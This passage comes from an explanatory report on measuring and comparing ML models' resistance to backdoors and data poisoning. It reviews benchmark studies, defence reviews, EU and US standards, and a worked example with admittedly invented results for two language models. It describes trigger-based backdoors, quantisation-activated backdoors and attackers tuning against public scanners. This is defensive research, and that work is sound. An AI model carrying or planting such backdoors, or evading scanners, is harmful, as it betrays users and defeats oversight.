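Part of the drop is unsurprising, because three of these attacks were designed for fine-tuning a pre-trained network. The clean-label backdoor is the exception. It was originally tested on networks trained from scratch, and both tests used 500 poisoned images.

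Schwarzschild and colleagues also changed the original conditions one at a time. Convex polytope's success rate fell from 88% to 19% when they randomly flipped and cropped the training images and used a more common optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights). The hidden-trigger backdoor's success rate fell to 18% on ResNet-18, a more widely used network than the one in the original test. Larger patches made both backdoors more successful. They concluded that the attacks "are not easily ranked", since the strongest in one setting was often not the strongest in another.

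Some results on Schwarzschild and colleagues' online leaderboard differ by architecture but may not show which architecture is more secure. Witches' Brew, a newer attack without a trigger, succeeded 45% of the time on ResNet-18, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. However, the attacker prepared the poisoned images using a ResNet-18. The attack may have succeeded less often on VGG11 because the images suited a different network, not because VGG11 resists poisoning. An attacker who prepared the images on VGG11 might have produced the opposite order.

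### What 183 papers on defences tested

The fullest evidence on how researchers test backdoor defences is the November 2025 review by Abad and colleagues, who recorded the methods of 183 defence papers from 2018 to 2025. Nearly all the papers came from nine leading AI and security conferences.

| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Released the code | about 80% |
| Tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 | over 73% |
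| Tested on ImageNet-1K | about 20% |
| Considered an adaptive attacker | about 58% |
| Reported ASR | about 65% at AI conferences, 80% at security conferences |
| Reported clean accuracy | about 48% at AI conferences, 39% at security conferences |
| Reported running time | about 5% |
| Reported how well the attack was hidden | 9 papers, or 5% |

The low figures for clean accuracy matter because a defence can always lower the ASR by damaging the model. The review is inconsistent about two of the other figures. Its conclusion says that 73% of defences were tested only on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which can't be right if, as it also reports, most papers used three datasets. Its introduction says that researchers almost never test against adaptive attackers, which is hard to reconcile with the 58% figure unless many papers discuss such an attacker without testing against one.

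Abad and colleagues then ran about 15 of the defences themselves, against 5 attacks on 4 architectures and 3 datasets. They attempted more than 3,000 experiments, and the 2,798 that succeeded took over 170 days of computing time.

The ranking of defences on small images did not carry over to the much larger ImageNet-1K. On CIFAR-100 with 1% of the data poisoned, two of the better defences, NAD and PDB, left the models with an average accuracy of about 65% and an attack success rate (ASR) of 33% to 37%. Metasift left them with an accuracy of only 12%. On ImageNet-1K, NAD ruined the models' accuracy and PDB did not finish within ten hours. Only Metasift worked, with an ASR of at most 1% and an accuracy of 66% to 80%. But Metasift works on the training data before training begins, so it can't help someone who has downloaded a finished model.

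The team ran every defence with its default settings, which they say probably made several look worse than they are. Careful tuning might fix some of the failures on ImageNet-1K. But an owner who doesn't know the trigger has little to guide that tuning, so the defaults are a realistic test.

To summarise how much a defence's results vary across datasets, the review introduces the Mean Absolute Difference Score:

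$$\text{MADS} = \frac{1}{E\,|D|}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|}\left|\text{ASR}_{e,i}-\mu_e\right|$$

Here $E$ is the number of experiments, $|D|$ is the number of datasets, and $\mu_e$ is the average ASR of experiment $e$ across the datasets. A defence that leaves ASRs of 5%, 10% and 60% on three datasets has an average of 25% and a score of 23.3 points. A defence that leaves 90% on all three gets a perfect score of 0, the same as one that leaves 0% on all three. The three defences with the best scores were Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB. On ImageNet-1K, the first two reduced accuracy to nearly zero and the third failed.

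The review compares defences, so any lesson for comparing models is an inference, though a reasonable one, because the choice of defence and dataset changed which network looked safer. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace cut the average ASR to about 7% on DenseNet-121 but only to 51% on a vision transformer. On ImageNet-1K with Metasift, by contrast, the transformer was the most usable of the four networks. Chance also affected the results, as the ASR varied widely for more than half of the defences across ten repeats of one CIFAR-100 experiment.

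### Testing models that other people trained

In *SecurityNet*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 910 public image classifiers, covering 220 architectures and 42 datasets, instead of training test models themselves. They argue that security researchers seldom tune their own test models carefully. For example, the CIFAR-100 models in well-known papers on two other kinds of attack averaged 69.0% accuracy, compared with 78.5% for the public models.

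This difference may matter for detectors. Neural Cleanse, the trigger search described earlier, flagged none of the clean models in its developers' experiments. Among public models that Zhang and colleagues assumed were clean, it flagged 20.9% of those trained on CIFAR-10 and 13.7% of those trained on photographs of house numbers. They inspected the triggers and judged them false alarms. One traced the outline of a bird and another the digit 8, so each covered most of what a person would look at. Neural Cleanse was also slow, taking 13 minutes for one small CIFAR-10 model. With 1,000 classes instead of 10, it would need at least 100 times as long, or about 22 hours.

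These false-alarm rates are closer to what a buyer would experience than rates from models trained in a laboratory. But nobody knows for certain that the public models are clean. If a few had backdoors, the study would count each one that Neural Cleanse found as a false alarm and each one it missed as a correct result. The study also can't measure how many backdoors a detector catches. Two other detectors, STRIP and NEO, raised no false alarms, but that doesn't show they can find backdoors, because a program that approved everything would also raise none. The study therefore can't show which detector is best, and it doesn't rank the models by backdoor security.

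### What a committee could fix

Six years after TrojanZoo, researchers still complain that results are hard to compare. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) introduces another benchmark, citing inconsistent settings and limited metrics in earlier work. The benchmark is for organisations that hold different facts about the same people and train a model together. Song and colleagues also note that studies of defences differ in their protocols, metrics and threat models.

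A standards committee could end much of this by requiring every study to report ASR with and without the trigger, clean accuracy, running time and the spread over repeated runs, by fixing trigger sizes, and by having a program choose the classes at random. The rules would also have to cover which images to poison, because Wu and colleagues found that this choice can change the ASR, especially at low poisoning rates.

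Agreed rules would only partly solve the problem of incompatible threat models. A committee could define a separate test, with its own score, for an attacker who poisons data, one who controls the training and one who edits finished weights. But combining the scores into one number requires judging how likely each attacker is, and that likelihood differs between a company that trains on web pages and one that downloads finished models.

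Money could solve the retraining problem for small networks. The successful runs in the review by Abad and colleagues took about an hour and a half each on average. At that rate, testing one more network against 15 defences, 5 attacks, 4 poisoning rates and 3 datasets would take 900 runs, or about 55 days of computing. Ten repeats would take a year and a half, though a laboratory with many processors could run them in parallel. Sharing results and trained models, as BackdoorBench does, can save some of this computing. But a new network still needs its own runs, and for a large language model, repeated pretraining would cost far too much.

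A committee could also keep the list of attacks up to date. In the review, the newest of the five most commonly tested attacks dates from 2021, and Wu and colleagues say that new attacks and defences are quickly defeated. Each update would make old scores obsolete unless somebody retested the old models. The committee should keep some old attacks, because Blended, from 2017, still worked against most defences in BackdoorBench.

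### What a committee could not fix

The committee could keep updating its list, but the list could not include attacks that nobody has invented yet. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) points out that researchers judge attacks and defences by different standards. An attack has to work only once, perhaps on one model under favourable conditions, while a defence has to hold up across many models, datasets and attackers. A claim that one model is more secure than another is similar to a claim about a defence, because one new attack can overturn it and no finite list of tests can establish it for all attacks.

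Attackers can also prepare for any published test, just as they can for a public scanner. BackdoorBench publishes its code and trained models. TrojAI hid its test models, but Pang and colleagues objected that this kept outsiders from seeing which attacks a detector had missed or trying attacks designed to evade it.

The committee could do better when testing susceptibility, because the evaluator plants the backdoor. If the committee picked the triggers at random after a supplier handed over the model, the supplier could not train the model to resist those triggers specifically. The supplier could still train it to resist the general type, such as small patches, but this training would also give users some real protection.

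The lack of ground truth is the hardest problem. A committee can produce labelled models by planting backdoors in some and leaving others clean, but it can't label the models on a download site, because the attacker may be the only person who knows about a well-hidden backdoor. It also can't check whether its planted backdoors resemble real ones, since there are almost no confirmed attacks.

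## How can two models be compared today?

Official documents give a buyer little help in choosing between two models. The US government's taxonomy of attacks, the EU's AI Act and a new European security standard all cover poisoned training data, but none sets a metric or a pass mark for backdoors. An evaluator can still make a defensible comparison by limiting it to a particular attacker and use.

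### What official documents require

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the NIST taxonomy, describes backdoor attacks and defences in detail, but its guidance is voluntary. It lists public benchmarks for other weaknesses, such as how easily a user can talk a language model out of its safety rules, but none for backdoors. It also says that results on defences are "routinely incomparable" because papers rely on different assumptions and methods.

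Article 15 of the AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" (European Commission, *Article 15*). Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned data and poisoned pre-trained components. The article doesn't define how much resistance is appropriate. Suppliers must declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but not a matching figure for security. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks, but that provision refers to accuracy and robustness, not cybersecurity.

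Article 15 also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties". That wording is a better fit for an attacker who poisons a supplier's data than for a supplier who plants a backdoor in its own product.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law firm Garrigues gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI built into regulated products.

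ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the European telecommunications standards body, is more concrete, especially about records. Developers must document where their public training data came from, because people will probably discover any poisoned data after training "(if at all)". For each model component they share, developers must also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Anyone who plans to use a released model must rerun its evaluations. The standard doesn't specify which evaluations to run or what result is good enough.

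A draft standard written to support Article 15, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), may go further. It has a clause on testing resistance to poisoning and another on acceptance criteria. Each is less than a page long, which leaves little room for a full test protocol. When a technique is not reasonably attainable, the draft also allows a supplier to use another measure, as long as the supplier justifies the choice in writing. Two suppliers could therefore both meet the standard without producing comparable evidence.

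The US government has run large-scale backdoor tests in the TrojAI programme, but these ranked detectors, not models. In the programme's final report, Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations make security testing routine and set up a certification body or an "AI Red Team" (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) to test models before they are used in critical systems. They add that no single safeguard is enough, so organisations should also check where their models and data came from, filter inputs and watch for unusual behaviour. Their recommendation doesn't include a pass mark, which a certification body would need.

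### A risk measure based on an ISO standard

*RMF* (2024) presents the Risk Measurement Framework, an attempt to produce numerical measurements by following an official standard, ISO/IEC 27004:2016, which covers how organisations measure their information security. Under that standard, an evaluator measures individual attributes, combines them into broader measures and compares the results with decision criteria.

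The framework has one measure of damage and three of the attacker's effort. Damage is the sum of four inverted scores, all taken after the attack:

$$D = (1-\text{accuracy}) + (1-\text{precision}) + (1-\text{recall}) + (1-F_1)$$

Precision is the share of images the model assigns to a class that really belong to it. Recall is the share of images in a class that the model labels correctly, and $F_1$ combines the two. The effort measures are the number of steps in the attack (such as choosing a trigger), the time it takes and the computing resources it uses.

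The researchers tested the framework on one small network that classifies German street signs. They used a clean-label backdoor attack and poisoned half of the training images. These are the scores, with damage calculated from the formula and as the paper reports it:

| Training data | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ | Damage, from the formula | Damage, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
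| Original | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.1 |
| Poisoned | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 3.89 | 4.62 |

The reported damage of 4.62 must be a mistake, because four scores between 0 and 1 can't add up to more than 4. The attack took 21 steps and 1,037 seconds, including training, and used 9% of the processor and about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory.

The researchers could not combine the effort measures, because steps, seconds and megabytes have no common unit. They reported four separate values and left the reader to interpret each one. They also had no figures for other attacks or for networks with defences, so they could not say whether 21 steps is a lot. They still rated the risk as critical, on a three-level scale whose levels are defined in words.

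These measures would not work well for comparing two models, although it is sensible to keep damage and effort separate. The number of steps describes the attack, so it would be 21 for both. Attack time includes training, so a network that trains slowly would look harder to attack. The damage score counts much the same errors four times. It also has no separate figure for ordinary images, so a well-hidden backdoor and an obviously ruined model could get the same score. The researchers poisoned half of the data, so the experiment doesn't show the least effort an attacker would need, which was one of the questions they set out to answer.

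### Deciding what to compare

To see how a better comparison would work, suppose a company is choosing between two language models, A and B, for a customer-support assistant. It will fine-tune the chosen model on past customer emails.

The company first writes down its threat model. Anyone can send it an email, so an attacker can poison the fine-tuning data, but only the company's own engineers can change the training program. The company worries about three backdoors, which make the assistant reveal another customer's details, insult the customer or send a malicious link. An attacker who wants another customer's details can write the trigger into their own message, so it can be a strange phrase. The other two backdoors harm ordinary customers, so their trigger has to be something customers write anyway, such as the name of a product.

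The company must next decide whether to compare presence, susceptibility or both. It needs to compare both, because a supplier may already have planted a backdoor and training on the emails may add one. It should keep the two sets of results separate. A company that planned to use the model unmodified could skip the tests of susceptibility to poisoned emails.

The company also has to choose which version of each model to test. Developers often quantise a model, which means storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which an attacker exploits quantisation so that a language model looks harmless at full precision but becomes harmful once quantised. If the company plans to run the quantised version, it should test that version. It should also scan the model again after fine-tuning, since some backdoors, such as BadBone, appear only when the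 user adapts the model.

### Checking where the models came from

Checking a model's origin takes much less work than running experiments, so it makes sense to do it first. The company can compute the hash of each downloaded file and compare it with the one the developer published. If they match, nobody has altered the file since the developer hashed it, unless an attacker also changed the published hash. The developer's original model could still contain a backdoor.

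Records of the training data also help. ETSI recommends that they include at least the source of each item, such as the web address, and the date the developer obtained it. If someone later reports that a website carried poisoned text in March, the developer can check whether its copy of the site dates from then. Vassilev and colleagues also describe poison forensics, which traces an attack discovered in use back to the training examples that caused it and requires access to the training data. Published weights are a poor substitute for these records, because people may not be able to find weaknesses in weights as they often can in open-source code.

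Suppose A has a matching hash and full data records, while B comes from an anonymous account and has neither. The company then has less reason to expect that B is clean, though this doesn't prove that B has a backdoor. How the company should interpret a scan depends heavily on what it expected beforehand. Under the ETSI standard, an operator who chooses a poorly documented model must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add safeguards.

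### Running the same tests on both models

To compare how likely the two models are to contain a backdoor, the company runs the same scanners on both downloads. It can't assume that a scanner works equally well on both, so it should also plant known backdoors in copies of each model and count how many the scanner finds. Suppose it finds 18 of 20 in copies of A but only 8 of 20 in copies of B. If both downloads pass, the result is much stronger evidence that A is clean, because a backdoored A would have had about a 10% chance of passing, compared with 60% for a backdoored B. These figures apply only to backdoors like the planted ones, not to those of an attacker who tested the model against the scanner before releasing it.

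To compare susceptibility, the company plants each of its three backdoors in both models, using the same emails and the same number of poisoned examples. It should keep that number low enough for some attacks to fail.

Using identical training settings isn't necessarily fair, because settings that work on one model can fail on another, as happened with Gemma4-12B and Qwen3.5-9B. It is fairer for the company to tune the attack on each model with the same number of trial runs, say 20, and keep the settings that work best on each. The company then trains new models with those settings from several random starting points and reports only the new results, because the best of 20 trial runs would partly reflect luck.

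The company also needs the usual controls. For each poisoned model, it needs to fine-tune another copy of the same base model on the same emails without the poison, then test both models with and without the trigger.

The company should write down the attacks, settings and number of runs before it sees any results. Otherwise it could change the outcome, even unintentionally, by dropping an inconvenient attack. It should also pay someone to look for new attacks on each model. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that researchers who propose a defence try to break it themselves, because many defences look strong until someone tries an attack they were not designed for. ETSI recommends independent testers, who have less reason to favour the model the company prefers.

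### Reporting the results

Suppose the company trains five models for each combination of model and attack, and the ASR has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between runs. Neither model misbehaves without the trigger. These are the invented results:

| Backdoor | ASR for A | ASR for B | A minus B, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal another customer's details | 90% | 20% | 70 (55 to 85) |
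| Insult the customer | 10% | 60% | −50 (−65 to −35) |
| Send a malicious link | 40% | 50% | −10 (−25 to 5) |

For a difference $d$, the interval is

$$d \pm 2.31 \times 10 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{5}}$$

or about 15 points either way. (The factor 2.31 is larger than the usual 1.96 because there are only five runs of each kind.) The first two differences are far too large to be chance. The third could easily be chance, so the company can't say which model resists the malicious-link backdoor better.

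The full report would also include each model's accuracy on ordinary emails, the scan results with the scanner's detection rate, and what the company learned about each model's origin. If both training pipelines have certified bounds, the report should list them separately, because they are only lower limits on resistance.

### When is one model safer?

A cautious rule is to call one model safer only if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. If $s_i$ is the ASR under attack $i$, then A is safer than B when

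$$s_i(A) \leq s_i(B) \text{ for every } i \qquad\text{and}\qquad s_i(A) < s_i(B) \text{ for at least one } i$$

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one thing better and nothing worse. Vassilev and colleagues recommend the same test for comparing defences, which often trade accuracy against robustness. They say nobody can call a new defence an improvement if it is better on one and worse on the other.

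The rule must allow for measurement error, since no experiment can show that two ASRs are exactly equal. The company could decide in advance to ignore differences of up to 5 points. A model would then count as at least as good as the other on an attack if the 95% interval for the difference rules out its ASR being more than 5 points higher. By this test, A is at least as good as B on insults and links, B is at least as good as A on customer details, and neither model is safer overall.

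Checking only which model has the lower ASR on each attack can mislead, because if two models were equally secure, one of them would still come out ahead on all three attacks about a quarter of the time by luck. The intervals guard against this, but they require many runs. If A and B had the same true ASR on some attack, the formula given earlier for the number of runs implies that the company would need about 63 runs of each model for an 80% chance of showing that A is at most 5 points worse.

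The rule will often fail to rank the two models, and it fails more often as the evaluator adds attacks. This is a drawback for a company that has to choose one of them. But when the rule does rank them, people who disagree about which attacks matter most can still accept the result, because a model with a lower ASR on every attack also has a lower weighted average ASR, whatever the weights.

### Choosing the weights

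If the company wants a single score anyway, it can average the three ASRs. With equal weights, A scores 47 and B scores 43, so B looks safer. But suppose the company cares most about its public reputation, and the assistant can see only order numbers. It might then give weights of 0.2 to revealing details, 0.5 to insults and 0.3 to links:

$$A: \; 0.2 \times 90 + 0.5 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 40 = 35$$

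$$B: \; 0.2 \times 20 + 0.5 \times 60 + 0.3 \times 50 = 49$$

Now A looks safer, by a wider margin than B had before, although the measurements are the same. If the company keeps the weight on links at 0.3, the winner changes when the weight on revealing details passes about 0.32. B wins under 51% of all possible sets of weights, so the choice of weights affects the result about as much as it could.

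The weights should reflect how likely and how harmful each attack is for this company, which testing the models cannot determine. This is a good reason to publish the whole table along with the score.

The company can also get a single answer without averaging. If an attacker could use whichever backdoor worked best, and all three did equal harm, the company should compare the highest ASRs. These are 90% for A and 60% for B, so B is the better choice. A company that handles medical records might instead set a limit and reject any model that reveals customer details more than 25% of the time. B is again the choice, however badly it does on insults.

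Sometimes the company can avoid the trade-off by changing the system around the model. The ETSI standard requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions it needs. Suppose the assistant can do its job without access to customer records, and the company removes personal details from the emails before fine-tuning. The first backdoor then has no personal data to reveal, so only insults and malicious links still matter. A's ASR is 50 points lower than B's on insults and, according to the interval, at most 5 points higher on links, where it may well be lower. For this assistant and these two attacks, the company can call A the safer model without weighting the attacks.
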